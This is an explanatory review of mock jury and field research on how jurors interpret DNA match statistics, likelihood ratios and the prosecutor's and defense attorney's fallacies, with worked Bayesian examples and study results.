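# How Jurors Understand Scientific and Statistical Evidence: Mock Jury and Field Research

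## How researchers test what jurors understand

Juries decide disputed facts in criminal trials in common-law countries, and in the United States they also decide many civil cases. Jurors are ordinary citizens, but much of what they hear comes from experts. A DNA analyst tells them how rare a genetic profile is, an epidemiologist estimates how much a chemical raises the risk of a disease, and an economist projects what an injured worker would have earned. In the American lawsuits over the weed killer Roundup, juries heard scientists disagree about whether the product had caused the plaintiffs' cancers, and some found for the plaintiffs while others found for the manufacturer, Monsanto.

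Doubts about whether laypeople can evaluate expert evidence date back to at least 1901, when Judge Learned Hand asked how a jury could judge between two experts who were called because jurors lacked their knowledge (quoted in Hans, 2025, *Juries Judging Science*). Bornstein (1999), in *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, dates systematic research on the question to the Chicago Jury Project of the 1950s and 1960s and to the first issue of the journal *Law and Human Behavior* in 1977.

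### Mock juries, field experiments and real jurors

Most of the evidence comes from mock jury studies, in which people who are not deciding a real case read, hear or watch trial material and then give judgments, alone or in groups. Because researchers write the trial material, they can tell half the participants that a DNA profile occurs in 1 person in 100 and the other half that it occurs in 1 in 1 million, keep everything else the same, and attribute any difference in judgments to the number. They also know what the number implies, so they can score the answers for accuracy.

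Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison. Ross (2024), in *Mock Juries, Real Trials*, points out that they also know the crime is invented and has no true culprit to find, and he doubts that even very good acting would make them forget it. Most studies don't have the trial acted out. Many give participants a written summary instead, and most leave out deliberation.

A field experiment takes place in real trials, with real stakes. Judges let researchers assign a procedure at random, so that jurors may take notes in some trials but not in others. Random assignment guards against the possibility that judges allow notes only in the harder cases. But researchers can vary only what a court will tolerate, and no court would let them swap one DNA statistic for another in a live prosecution. Field experiments therefore work well for testing whether a procedure helps, but poorly for testing how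 jurors react to a particular number. The evidence also differs from trial to trial, which makes the results much noisier, and there is no known correct answer to check the jurors' conclusions against.

Researchers can also study real jurors without intervening in the trial, by surveying them after the verdict or, very rarely, by recording their deliberations. Surveys are excellent for learning how jurors experienced a trial, but Ross thinks they are a much weaker guide to how jurors reasoned, because people forget and give answers that make them look good. Recordings would settle many arguments, but British and Canadian statutes restrict this kind of research, and courts elsewhere regard the privacy of the jury room as nearly sacred. The main exception Ross names is a project in Arizona, where researchers gained access to the live deliberations of civil juries.

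Different research methods can produce different answers. Ross gives the example of whether jurors in England and Scotland believe "rape myths", false stereotypes about how victims behave. Post-trial surveys of real jurors in England and Wales found that hardly any did. A systematic review of mock jury studies, on which the Scottish Government relied, found overwhelming evidence that they did. Of the review's 28 studies on whether such beliefs make people reluctant to convict, 25 reported a link, but only two of the 28 included deliberation. Neither result refutes the other, since real jurors may hide their beliefs from a survey and mock jurors may express beliefs that a real trial would have tempered.

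Another approach compares juries' verdicts with judges' opinions. In the Chicago project, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges to write down the verdict they would have reached. By Valerie Hans's account, judge and jury agreed in 78% of criminal trials and 78% of civil trials, and later work traced the disagreements mostly to cases in which the evidence could support either side. This is decent evidence that juries are not erratic. It is weaker evidence that they understand the science, because judges rely on many of the same mental shortcuts as everyone else and because a jury can decide sensibly without following the science. Hans cites the legal sociologist Richard Lempert's description of a trade-secrets trial in which complex chemistry seemed to baffle the jurors, yet all but one favored a verdict he considered sensible.

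### Students, written summaries and lone jurors

Most of the evidence comes from mock jury studies, and the most common criticism of them is that they use undergraduates as jurors. Bornstein collected 26 studies that compared students with other adults, including people from jury pools and voter lists, and found an overall difference in verdicts in only five. When the groups differed, students were usually more lenient. Only two of the 26 studies showed an interaction, meaning that some feature of the trial affected students and other adults differently.

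The choice of participants can matter a lot when a study tests whether people understand a number, even if it matters less for verdicts. Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken asked people to judge statements from real cases about DNA-style match statistics. Some of the statements contained the prosecutor's fallacy, which treats the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent as the probability that he is innocent. The share who accepted these statements ranged from 15% among criminal-justice professionals to 69% among forensic-medicine students, with forensic-science students at 32%.

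Bornstein's review found that most simulations used written material and that they became less realistic over the first twenty years of *Law and Human Behavior*. As with samples, though, the few direct comparisons of written, taped and live trials seldom found different judgments. There are exceptions, and *Intimate partner rape*, a recent mock jury study, cites research in which participants blamed a victim less after watching a video than after reading a vignette. Format may also matter for statistics, because a reader can reread "1 in 1,000", whereas a juror in court may hear it once, in the middle of an hour of testimony. The meta-analysis *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions* highlights an expensive alternative, a Scottish project that used hour-long trial videos, with scripts that legal professionals helped to write and actors performing in a real courtroom. Diamond (1997)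 complained that the field had no theory or body of data to indicate when such expense is necessary, and this still seems fair.

Deliberation is the hardest feature of a trial to include because each jury produces only one verdict. With juries of twelve, 240 participants yield 20 verdicts, compared with 240 if each participant decides alone. Researchers who omit deliberation sometimes cite research that at most 15% of jurors change their minds in the jury room, as *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence*, a Canadian mock jury study, does. But 15% of twelve is about two people, enough to change the outcome in a divided jury, and deliberation can also lead a juror to drop a mistaken reason for her verdict without changing the verdict itself. Ross proposes a compromise in which mock juries attend real trials and then deliberate, so that at least the witnesses and evidence are real.

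### What a match is worth

To tell whether jurors misjudge a statistic, researchers need to know how strongly it supports a conclusion. Suppose a laboratory finds that a suspect's DNA profile matches a trace from a crime scene. The random match probability (RMP) is the chance that a person picked at random from the relevant population would also have that profile. An RMP of 1 in 1,000 means that about one in every thousand unrelated people would match.

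The likelihood ratio, or LR, is more general. It compares how probable the evidence is under two rival hypotheses, here that the suspect left the trace (H1) and that somebody else did (H2):

LR = P(evidence if H1) ÷ P(evidence if H2)

With a clean DNA sample from one person, the true source is certain to match, so the top of the likelihood ratio (LR) is 1 and the bottom is the random match probability (RMP). An RMP of 1 in 1,000 therefore gives an LR of 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000, and the two figures carry the same information. The RMP leaves out information when the same source does not always leave the same mark. Suppose a scratch on a shoe sole would show up in half the prints from that shoe and in 1 in 100 prints from other shoes. The LR is 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50, so an expert who quoted only the 1 in 100 would make the evidence look twice as strong as it is. For this reason, Morrison, Bali and colleagues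 (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios*, argue that experts in most branches of forensic science should report the whole ratio.

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for using the number. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives H1 against H2 before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are what those odds should become afterwards.

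Suppose 10,000 people in a town could have left the trace, one of them did, and only the DNA singles out the suspect. If the RMP is 1 in 1,000, about 10 of the 9,999 people who did not leave the trace will match by chance. Adding the true source makes about 11 matching people, including the suspect, so his chance of being the source is about 1 in 11, or 9%. The formula gives the same answer, since prior odds of 1 to 9,999 multiplied by 1,000 are about 1 to 10.

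Many people find this result startling, because "1 in 1,000" sounds like near-certainty. The match did a great deal of work, though, since it took the suspect from a 0.01% chance to 9%. What it could not do was make up for the lack of any other reason to suspect him. Other evidence changes the picture quickly:

| Before the DNA result, the suspect is… | Prior odds | Posterior odds (LR of 1,000) | Chance that he is the source |
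| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one of 10,000 equally likely people | 1 to 9,999 | about 1 to 10 | 9% |
| one of 100 equally likely people | 1 to 99 | about 10 to 1 | 91% |
| as likely as not to be the source | 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Fewer people match a rarer profile by coincidence, but some still may. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, point out that with a random match probability of 1 in 1 million, a country the size of the United States may well have more than 300 people who would match. These figures assume that the laboratory made no mistake.

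### Measuring the weight a juror gives

Rearranged, the same formula lets a researcher measure how much weight a juror gave the evidence. The researcher asks for the juror's odds before and after the expert testifies and divides the second by the first to get the effective likelihood ratio. Suppose a mock juror puts the chance that the suspect is the source at 20% beforehand (odds of 1 to 4) and 80% afterwards (odds of 4 to 1). The juror's effective likelihood ratio is 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16. If the expert had presented a likelihood ratio of 1,000, Bayes' theorem would have given odds of 250 to 1, or 99.6%. The juror's final odds are therefore too low by a factor of more than 60, a gap that looks much smaller in percentages. Of the 17 papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, nine tested whether participants changed their beliefs by the amount Bayes' theorem prescribes, and they usually found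 that participants changed them by less.

When jurors give evidence less weight than its likelihood ratio warrants, researchers cannot always tell how much of the gap comes from the jurors and how much from the questionnaire. If participants must answer in whole percentages between 1 and 99, the largest possible move is from odds of 1 to 99 up to 99 to 1, an effective likelihood ratio of 9,801. No one using that scale can give a likelihood ratio of 1 million its full weight. Thompson and Newman gave some participants a scale whose steps grow tenfold, up to "9,999,999 chances in 10 million". Morrison and colleagues object that people may pick a spot near the top of whatever scale they get, with little regard for its numbers. They prefer to let participants write down any odds they like.

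They also criticize the question put to jurors. In seven of the 17 papers, researchers asked for the probability that the defendant was guilty, although the expert had spoken only about the source of the trace. A juror may be sure that the defendant left the shoeprint and still think that he visited the house on another day. Her belief in his guilt then changes less than the likelihood ratio would suggest, but she has not made an error.

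### Several things called comprehension

Kristy Martire, Gary Edmond and colleagues listed separate indicators for what earlier researchers had often lumped together as "understanding". Research in this area relies mostly on three of them.

- Sensitivity means giving stronger evidence more weight than weaker evidence. A juror who moves further for an LR of 10,000 than for an LR of 10 is sensitive, however far she moves.
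- Orthodoxy means changing one's belief by the amount Bayes' theorem prescribes. The juror's effective likelihood ratio should equal, or nearly equal, the one the expert presented.
- Coherence means interpreting the statistic without a logical error, such as the prosecutor's fallacy or taking weak evidence for a hypothesis as evidence against it.

The other two are consistency, which means giving equal weight to evidence of equal strength (such as a random match probability of 1 in 1,000 and a likelihood ratio of 1,000), and ability, which means applying what the expert explained to a new problem.

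Sensitivity is the easiest of these to pass, perhaps too easy. Most experiments compare only two strengths of evidence. Gianni Ribeiro and colleagues compared five, and found that average beliefs were about the same for likelihood ratios of 5 and 55, then higher but again about the same for 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may sort the numbers into "small" and "big", with the border somewhere between 100 and 450. Someone who does that will look sensitive in any experiment with one value on each side of the border. Morrison and colleagues based this conjecture on a comparison of different studies, and nobody had tested it directly when they wrote.

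A single juror can also do well on one indicator and badly on another. Suppose two jurors start at odds of 1 to 100 and hear an LR of 1,000, which should take them to 10 to 1. Anna understands the figure but doubts the laboratory, and she ends at 1 to 10. Ben mistakes the expert's figure for the odds that the suspect is the source, and he ends at 1,000 to 1. Anna is coherent but unorthodox, Ben is both incoherent and unorthodox, and either might well respond more strongly to a larger LR. If Ben had started at even odds, the same mistake would have taken him to 1,000 to 1, which is the correct result under Bayes' theorem, and a researcher could not have detected the mistake from his answers alone.

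William Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2025 experiment in which participants watched videotaped testimony with a likelihood ratio of either 30 or 3,000. Participants tended to give the larger figure more weight, so as a group they were sensitive to the strength of the evidence. But many started at even odds, which made their answers ambiguous in the same way as Ben's. Excluding those cases, only 2 of the 272 participants who heard no explanation of likelihood ratios updated as Bayes' theorem requires, while 47 gave answers that fit the prosecutor's fallacy. The experiment could therefore be cited as evidence that jurors understood the testimony or that they failed to understand it.

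Orthodoxy raises a further question, namely what the juror should be orthodox about. Measured against the expert's figure, Anna fails. Thompson and Newman compared each participant with a Bayesian model that takes in the participant's own estimates of the chance of a coincidental match, a laboratory error and a frame-up. Against that yardstick Anna might do perfectly well, since a person who thinks laboratories often slip has good reason to discount what they report. (Thompson and Newman call this agreement "coherence", so the same word has a different sense in their paper and on Martire and Edmond's list.)

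### The story model

All of these measures treat a juror as someone who holds a probability and revises it. In the best-known psychological account of jurors, Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, jurors turn the testimony into a narrative of what happened as they hear it, rather than tallying the evidence for each side. They fill in the narrative using their knowledge of the world and their sense of how stories usually go, then choose the verdict that best fits the finished story. As Hans summarizes the model, jurors easily absorb evidence that fits the developing story but may leave out evidence that does not.

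If a witness saw the defendant run from the house, jurors can easily fit that into a story. A statistic such as "one person in a thousand would match" has no character, motive or sequence, so a juror has to work out where it belongs. For this reason, Hans expects jurors to use scientific evidence less than they should. The story model also raises a doubt about the measurements, because a story does not come with prior odds. When a researcher asks for a percentage before and after the expert testifies, a participant who thinks in stories has to translate, and "80%" may be her way of saying that she now finds the prosecution's account convincing. If she said 20% at the start, the two answers give an effective likelihood ratio of 16, but the researcher cannot tell from them whether she misunderstood the expert or only picked a round number for "convinced".

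## The prosecutor's fallacy and the defense attorney's fallacy

In the town of 10,000 people, a DNA match with a random match probability of 1 in 1,000 gave the suspect a 9% chance of being the source of the trace. Two common mistakes produce very different answers from the same match, and each is named after the side it usually helps.

The prosecutor's fallacy mistakes the chance of a match given innocence for the chance of innocence given a match. In the town example, someone who commits it reasons that because only 1 innocent person in 1,000 would match, the chance that this man is innocent is 1 in 1,000 and the chance that he left the trace is 99.9%. Counting people shows the mistake. Of the 9,999 townspeople who did not leave the trace, about 10 match, or 1 in 1,000. Of the 11 or so people who match, about 10 did not leave the trace, or 91%. The expert's testimony gives the first proportion,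 but the jury needs the second. Ben, the juror in the earlier example who took a likelihood ratio for the odds that the suspect was the source, committed the same fallacy in another form.

The defense attorney's fallacy treats a match as worthless because other people would match too. In the town, about ten other people have the profile, so someone who commits this fallacy says that the match only puts the suspect in a group of eleven and that the jury can ignore it. The count is right, and so is the 9% probability if nothing else points to the suspect. But the match still raised the odds from 1:9,999 to about 1:10 by ruling out some 9,989 people. Any other evidence against him now has to distinguish him from about ten people instead of thousands.

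Thompson and Schumann named both fallacies in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987). An experienced deputy district attorney had insisted to one of them that the probability of guilt is 1 minus the frequency of the matching trait, so that sharing a blood type found in 10% of people makes a defendant 90% likely to be guilty. They point out that by the same reasoning, if 10% of people own a briefcase, a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer. They had heard the opposite mistake from a defense attorney and thought that appellate judges made it too. They cite *People v. Robinson* (1970), in which New York's highest court held that a match on type A blood had no probative value because so many people have it. Roughly two in five Americans have type A blood, so a match has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 and does have some probative value, though not much.

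### When the prosecutor's fallacy changes the answer

The prosecutor's fallacy leaves out everything else that the jury knows about the suspect, so it gives the same answer however strong or weak the rest of the case is. The correct answer moves a great deal:

| Chance that he is the source before the match | Correct chance after a 1-in-10 match | Correct chance after a 1-in-1,000 match |
| --- | --- | --- |
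| 0.01% (one of 10,000 people) | 0.1% | 9% |
| 20% | 71% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 98% | 99.98% |
| *Answer under the prosecutor's fallacy* | *90%* | *99.9%* |

When the trait is common and the prior probability of guilt is 80%, the prosecutor's fallacy favors the defense. The fallacy causes almost no error at a prior probability of 50%, because the prior odds are then 1 to 1 and the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio.

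Thompson and Schumann concluded that the fallacy matters most when the trait is more common than 1 in 100 and the prior is not close to 50%. Their conclusion seems right for someone the police already had reason to suspect. It fails for someone who came to their attention only through the match, as in the top row, where the fallacy is off by 90 percentage points even with a 1-in-1,000 profile.

In the Australian case *R v Keir*, the trial judge committed the prosecutor's fallacy. The prosecution argued that bone fragments from the defendant's backyard belonged to his missing wife. An expert testified that the DNA result was 660,000 times more likely if the bones were hers than if they were not, and the judge restated this as odds of 660,000 to 1 that they were hers. The New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal overturned the murder conviction in 2002 and ordered a new trial. The judge's figure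 may not have been far off, since a missing wife and bones in her husband's yard are already a good reason to think the bones are hers. But the judge presented the odds as a scientific finding, when they also depended on the other evidence, which was for the jury to weigh.

### Thompson and Schumann's experiments

In their first experiment, 144 undergraduates read about a liquor store robbery by a man in a ski mask. The police caught a man nearby who matched the clerk's description of the robber's height, weight and clothing, and found the mask and the money in a trash can. On this evidence, the students put the chance that he "really did it" at 25% on average. They then read that his hair was microscopically indistinguishable from a hair inside the mask. The expert gave half of them a conditional probability, a 2% chance that the hairs would be indistinguishable if the suspect were innocent.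 The expert told the other half that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

| | "2% chance if he were innocent" | "2% of people, about 20,000 in the city" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final estimate of exactly 98% (counted as prosecutor's fallacy) | 16 of 72 (22%) | 3 of 72 (4%) |
| Final estimate same as first (counted as defense attorney's fallacy) | 6 of 72 (8%) | 12 of 72 (17%) |
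| Average final estimate of guilt | 72% | 53% |

The two statements give the same information about the hair, but the conditional wording produced five times as many apparent prosecutor's fallacies. The difference in defense attorney's fallacies was only marginally significant. About three quarters of the students committed neither fallacy, and most of those raised their estimates by too little. If each student had applied Bayes' theorem to their own starting estimate, the average estimate would have been 93%.

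The counts are approximate. A student who started at 50% should have finished at 98%, so some of the 19 apparent fallacies may have been correct answers. But when Thompson and Schumann asked participants to explain their answers, those who answered 98% commonly said that the figure followed directly from the 2%, or that there was only a 2% chance that someone else did it. The count also missed any student who reasoned this way but lowered the answer by a few points out of caution. The rule for the defense attorney's fallacy includes anyone who distrusted hair comparison and so had a sensible reason not to change their estimate. These problems have little effect on the comparison between wordings, because the researchers assigned students to the two groups at random and applied the same rules to both.

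The second experiment tested what happens when somebody argues for a fallacy. Seventy-three undergraduates read about a murder in which the victim had wounded the killer, who left blood of a type found in 1 person in 100. A detective noticed a neighbor wearing a bandage, put the chance of his guilt at 10%, and later learned that he had the rare blood type. The students had to say what the detective's new estimate should be. The correct answer is 92%. Only 1 in 100 of the other possible suspects has this blood type, so the match cuts their combined 90% to 0.9% and leaves the neighbor's 10% unchanged, which makes his share 10 out of 10.9.

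Each student read two arguments, in one of two orders, and answered questions after each. According to one, there was a 1% chance that someone else was the killer, so the suspect was 99% likely to be guilty. According to the other, about 2,000 people in a city of 200,000 would share the blood type, so the match had little relevance.

Of the 73 students, 50 called the defense argument correct, 21 called the prosecution argument correct, and 16 rejected both. Forty-eight students (66%) said at least once that the detective should not revise his estimate at all, and only three gave the 99% answer. Part of the defense argument's appeal is presumably that it starts with a correct count of about 2,000 such people, and some students who marked it correct may have been endorsing only that count. But students who left the estimate at 10% had accepted the conclusion too.

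The order in which students read the arguments did not significantly affect which fallacy they committed. Of the 37 students who had so far read only the prosecution's argument, 18 gave the match no weight. Thompson and Schumann guess that these students noticed something "fishy" in the argument and disregarded the blood evidence along with it. The arguments did affect the size of the estimates, which averaged 31% after the prosecution argument and 24% after the defense argument. Students who read the prosecution argument first gave higher estimates throughout. All of these averages were far below 92%. Every student read at least one fallacious argument before answering, so the experiment can't show how many would have ignored the match unprompted. The only hint is the much lower rate in the robbery study, which used a different case.

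Thompson and Schumann concluded that courts could reduce the prosecutor's fallacy by forbidding the conditional wording and requiring the expert to say how many people in the area would match, but that more jurors would then undervalue the match or ignore it.

### A study that did not find the prosecutor's fallacy

Goodman's (1986) dissertation, *Probabilistic Scientific Evidence*, looked for the prosecutor's fallacy in two studies and found no support for it. In the first, 233 psychology students judged a case after hearing that the frequency of a matching blood type was 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1%, or after hearing no frequency. In the second, 223 jurors read a summary of an arson case that depended on matching gasoline samples. Goodman varied whether the figure appeared as "1 in 1,000" or "0.1%", whether jurors applied the civil or criminal standard of proof, and whether they saw a visual aid.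 None of the three significantly affected verdicts.

Her participants avoided the fallacy, but not because they understood the statistics. Both groups made many errors on questions about the probability evidence, and the students gave it less weight than Bayes' theorem implies.

Several differences could explain why Goodman disagrees with Thompson and Schumann. She described the fallacy as confusing the probability evidence with the burden of proof, a narrower and somewhat different mistake from subtracting a frequency from 1. She also seems to have given participants plain frequencies, which resemble the wording that produced the fallacy in only 4% of Thompson and Schumann's students. Her arson study used only a frequency of 1 in 1,000, which makes the fallacy hard to detect because anyone with a moderate prior should reach a probability above 99% without committing it. The disagreement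 is also smaller than the main findings suggest. In their murder experiment, Thompson and Schumann found the prosecutor's fallacy in only 4% of participants, and in both of their experiments, as in Goodman's student study, people tended to give the match too little weight.

Later studies have produced both low and high rates of the prosecutor's fallacy, and the main reason seems to be that they used different tasks. When Dale Nance and Scott Morris gave former jurors and members of jury pools a match statistic of 1 in 25, only 2% gave the 96% answer that the fallacy implies, rising to 8% when the expert used a likelihood ratio. Thompson and Newman instead showed people written interpretations of the testimony and asked whether each was correct. They found that 78% of those who had seen a random match probability accepted at least one version of the fallacy, as did 86% of those who had seen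 a likelihood ratio. In their review, Morrison and colleagues suspect that these participants approved sentences that resembled the testimony without noticing the difference. They take the low rates as a sign that the fallacy may be less common than people fear. Still, a prosecutor's closing speech can contain such a sentence, and jurors have to catch the error as they listen.

### Whether explaining the statistic helps

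If jurors misread a likelihood ratio because nobody has told them what it means, an expert should be able to fix the problem by explaining it. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) tested this in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, the videotaped-testimony experiment described earlier, in which the expert had compared voice recordings. Some participants also heard the expert explain what a likelihood ratio means. The researchers also varied the background facts so that some participants would begin with lower odds than others.

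Excluding people who started at even odds, 7 of the 232 participants who heard the explanation (3%) updated correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 who did not hear it (0.7%). Only nine people in total updated correctly, so this difference is based on very few cases. Of those who heard the explanation, 13% gave answers consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 17% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thompson and colleagues concluded that they had no convincing evidence that the explanation improved understanding.

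A chart showing the correct final probability for each starting probability did no better in Nance and Morris's study. Of the participants who received it, 9% gave the fallacious answer, about the same as without the chart. Explanations may work better on people who have time to study them. The criminal-justice professionals in Taroni and Aitken's study accepted fallacious statements far less often than the students did. For barristers, the Council of the Inns of Court and Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (2019) includes a worked example of both fallacies.

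The design of the 2025 experiment probably made its results harder to interpret. Participants first said whether the suspect was more likely, less likely or equally likely to be the speaker, and anyone who chose "equally likely" was recorded as having odds of exactly 1 to 1. Morrison and colleagues think this may have increased the number of people who started at even odds, where the fallacy and correct reasoning give the same answer. They recommend writing cases that lead participants to start well below even odds. For example, a juror who starts at 1 to 100 and hears a likelihood ratio of 3,000 should end at 30 to 1, but a juror who commits the fallacy will answer 3,000 to 1.

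## Whether jurors give statistical evidence too little or too much weight

Most mock jurors commit neither fallacy, but they can still give a match much more or much less weight than it deserves. Some lawyers and psychologists have long expected a precise number to overwhelm the rest of the evidence, while others have expected jurors to hardly respond to it.

### Tribe's objection to numbers in court

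In 1970 Finkelstein and Fairley, a legal scholar and a statistician, proposed that expert witnesses show jurors how to apply Bayes' theorem. In their example, the police find a palm print like the defendant's on the knife that killed his girlfriend, and 1 person in 1,000 has a similar print. Each juror would first estimate the probability of guilt from the other evidence, such as the couple's quarrels. The expert would then show a table of how the print changes each starting probability, with 25% rising to 99.7%. Most people in an informal survey had given lower answers without the theorem, so Finkelstein and Fairley thought it would keep jurors from giving matches too little weight.

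In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe (1971) feared that jurors would give mathematical evidence too much weight. Laypeople are impressed by mathematical arguments they cannot check, so they may believe a worthless one. He cited the 1899 trial of Alfred Dreyfus, a French army captain accused of writing a document that reached the Germans. Prosecution witnesses calculated the odds of various coincidences in the handwriting. The calculations were nonsense, and lawyers on both sides said they had not understood them, but the judges convicted Dreyfus. A historian of the affair thought the scientific phrasing had impressed the judges, though Tribe conceded that this would be hard to verify.

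His more recent example was *People v. Collins*, a California robbery case. The prosecutor had a mathematics instructor multiply assumed frequencies for six features of the robber and her driver, including 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. The product was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. Nobody had offered evidence for the six figures, and the features overlapped, since many men with beards also have mustaches. The court also worried that jurors would ignore whatever they could not quantify, such as the chance that a witness was mistaken or the robbers wore disguises.

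Tribe found a similar omission in the palm-print example. Finkelstein and Fairley had assumed that if the defendant was innocent, a print matching his could be on the knife only by coincidence, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. But the killer might have worn gloves and planted the defendant's knife. If *f* is the frequency of the print and *F* is the chance of a frame-up, the probability of finding a matching print when the defendant is innocent is *f* + *F*. If *F* is 2%, the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to 1 ÷ 0.021, or about 48, and a juror who initially put the probability of guilt at 25% should raise it to 94% instead of 99.7%.

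Tribe argued that numbers distort judgment, noting that even two experts had overlooked the possibility of a frame-up. But that possibility is also a good reason for jurors to give a statistic less weight than the simple formula prescribes.

The Minnesota Supreme Court relied on Tribe when it restricted match statistics. In *State v. Carlson* (1978), a hair expert had testified to a 1-in-800 chance that pubic hairs found on the victim were not the defendant's. This statement is an example of the prosecutor's fallacy, but the court objected more broadly to the effect that any such probability might have on jurors. In a 1987 rape case, the court let the prosecution say how common each matching genetic marker was, but not that only 3.6% of people had all of them. Thompson (1989), in *Are Juries Competent to Evaluate Statistical Evidence?*, knew of no other appellate court as restrictive. Thompson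 and Schumann noted that most American courts admitted such figures because they thought jurors were unlikely to be misled.

### Evidence that jurors respond too little

In *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, Saks and Kidd replied that Tribe had offered no evidence for his assumptions about how people reason. They drew on psychological experiments in which people neglected base rates, meaning how common something is. In one well-known problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness to a hit-and-run says the cab was blue, and witnesses in those conditions name the right color 80% of the time. Of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue. The chance that the cab was blue is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, but people typically answer 80%.

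Saks and Kidd concluded that courts should worry less about statistics overwhelming jurors than about getting jurors to use them at all. According to Thompson et al. in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, later commentators largely shared this concern. But Thompson argued that the cab problem is an awkward guide to forensic evidence because its statistic describes how common the outcome itself is, whereas a blood-type frequency describes how often an innocent person would match. Someone who answers 80% in the cab problem ignores the starting odds and repeats the witness's accuracy. A juror who commits the prosecutor's fallacy treats a match probability the same way, so this habit can also make jurors give a match too much weight.

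Experiments with trial evidence have mostly found that jurors give statistics too little weight, a pattern psychologists call conservatism. In 1989 Thompson listed six experiments in which participants, on average, raised their estimates of guilt by less than Bayes' theorem prescribes. *Bayes' Theorem in the Trial Process* (Faigman and Baglioni, 1988) reports one of them, in which 180 continuing-education students read a transcript with blood-group evidence and an expert's explanation of how to use it with Bayes' theorem. Most virtually ignored both the statistic and the explanation. The exceptions were those who read about blood group AB, the rarest of the four main groups, and those who explicitly stated a prior probability. Most experiments ask participants for a starting estimate, but real trials do not. If stating an estimate prompts people to use the statistic, actual jurors may use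 it even less than mock jurors do.

Smith, Penrod and colleagues (1996), in *Jurors' Use of Probabilistic Evidence*, found a much smaller shortfall. They showed 189 participants one of 16 versions of a condensed trial on videotape and asked for judgments after each of four witnesses and at the end. The versions differed in seven respects, including the strength of the statistical evidence, the strength of the other evidence, and whether participants received instruction in Bayes' theorem. Only the strength of the two kinds of evidence affected verdicts. On average, participants gave the statistics slightly less weight than a Bayesian norm calculated for each person. Some gave them far too much weight and others far too little, even after the instruction.

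Nance and Morris's chart of starting and final probabilities came close to a test of Finkelstein and Fairley's proposal. When the expert reported a likelihood ratio of 25, participants without the chart had median effective likelihood ratios between 4.5 and 9.0, and those with it had medians between 4.1 and 5.4. In a later study with a likelihood ratio of 40,000, the median was 7.0 with or without the chart. In these figures, which Morrison and colleagues collected, participants gave roughly the same weight to evidence that was 1,600 times as strong.

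*Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) describes two usual explanations for conservatism, the tendency to give evidence too little weight. Jurors may misjudge the strength of the new evidence, or they may judge it correctly but combine it badly with what they already believed. Suppose a juror puts the chance of guilt at 25% and then learns that the defendant matches on a trait found in 2% of people. Bayes' theorem gives 94%, but averaging 25% and 98% would give about 62%. In Thompson and Schumann's robbery experiment, which also used a 2% trait, participants' estimates averaged 25% before they learned of the match and 63% after. The similarity to 62% may be a coincidence, because individual answers varied widely, but averaging is an easy mistake to make with percentages.

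### When a match gets too much weight

Jurors can give a match more weight when a lawyer argues the prosecutor's fallacy and nobody rebuts it. Schumann and Thompson tested this in an experiment Thompson describes. They had 116 mock jurors watch a four-hour videotaped trial, adapted from a real California murder case, with experienced criminal lawyers and a real judge. The case was weak except for blood at the scene that matched the defendant on markers found in 2% of people. They varied whether the prosecutor argued the prosecutor's fallacy and whether the defense argued the defense attorney's fallacy. Each argument took less than a minute of a longer closing speech. A control group heard nothing about the blood match.

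Before deliberating, about half of the jurors voted guilty, with no significant difference between versions. After deliberating in groups of six, 70% of those who had heard only the prosecutor's fallacy voted guilty, and the average estimate of the probability of guilt in that group was 85%. In the other versions, 17% to 30% voted guilty and estimates averaged 51% to 59%. The blood evidence made little difference when jurors did not hear the fallacy or also heard the defense's counterargument.

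The 85% estimate may not give the match too much weight. A match on a trait that 2% of people have has a likelihood ratio of 50, so someone who put the chance of guilt at 50% before learning of the match should raise it to 98%. An estimate of 85% would be too high only for someone who started below about 10%. The fallacy may well have brought this group closer to the right answer, even though the reasoning was faulty.

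When the case is weaker, the same reasoning leads to serious error, as it did in the town of 10,000 people. Smith and colleagues recommended more research with weak nonstatistical evidence, where this danger is greatest. Jurors can also give a match too much weight by focusing on the random match probability and overlooking the chance of a laboratory error.

### Medians below ten

Morrison and colleagues found that average effective likelihood ratios, which measure how much participants changed their odds after hearing the evidence, were weaker than the experts' figures in eight of the nine papers that tested this. When an expert presented evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 million, the median effective likelihood ratio was often below ten. Participants gave the evidence too little weight whether the expert used a likelihood ratio, a random match probability or a verbal statement of support,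 and no format consistently did better than the others.

The possible exception is a 2016 paper by Bayer and colleagues, in which participants who also saw a scale translating numbers into words gave the evidence about the right weight, to the nearest power of ten. Participants answered on an eight-level scale before the evidence and on a five-level scale afterwards, and Morrison and colleagues could not work out how Bayer and colleagues had converted these answers into likelihood ratios.

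Morrison and colleagues suggest that jurors sort numbers into "small" and "big", with a border between 100 and 450, which could explain why so many different figures produced such similar answers. In an experiment by Kristy Martire and colleagues, participants gave a likelihood ratio of 450 more weight than one of 4.5, but gave 495,000 no more weight than 450. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise found no difference between 5,500 and 5.5 million. Thompson and Newman's participants distinguished 100 from 1 million when the evidence was DNA, which suggests that 100 counts as small.

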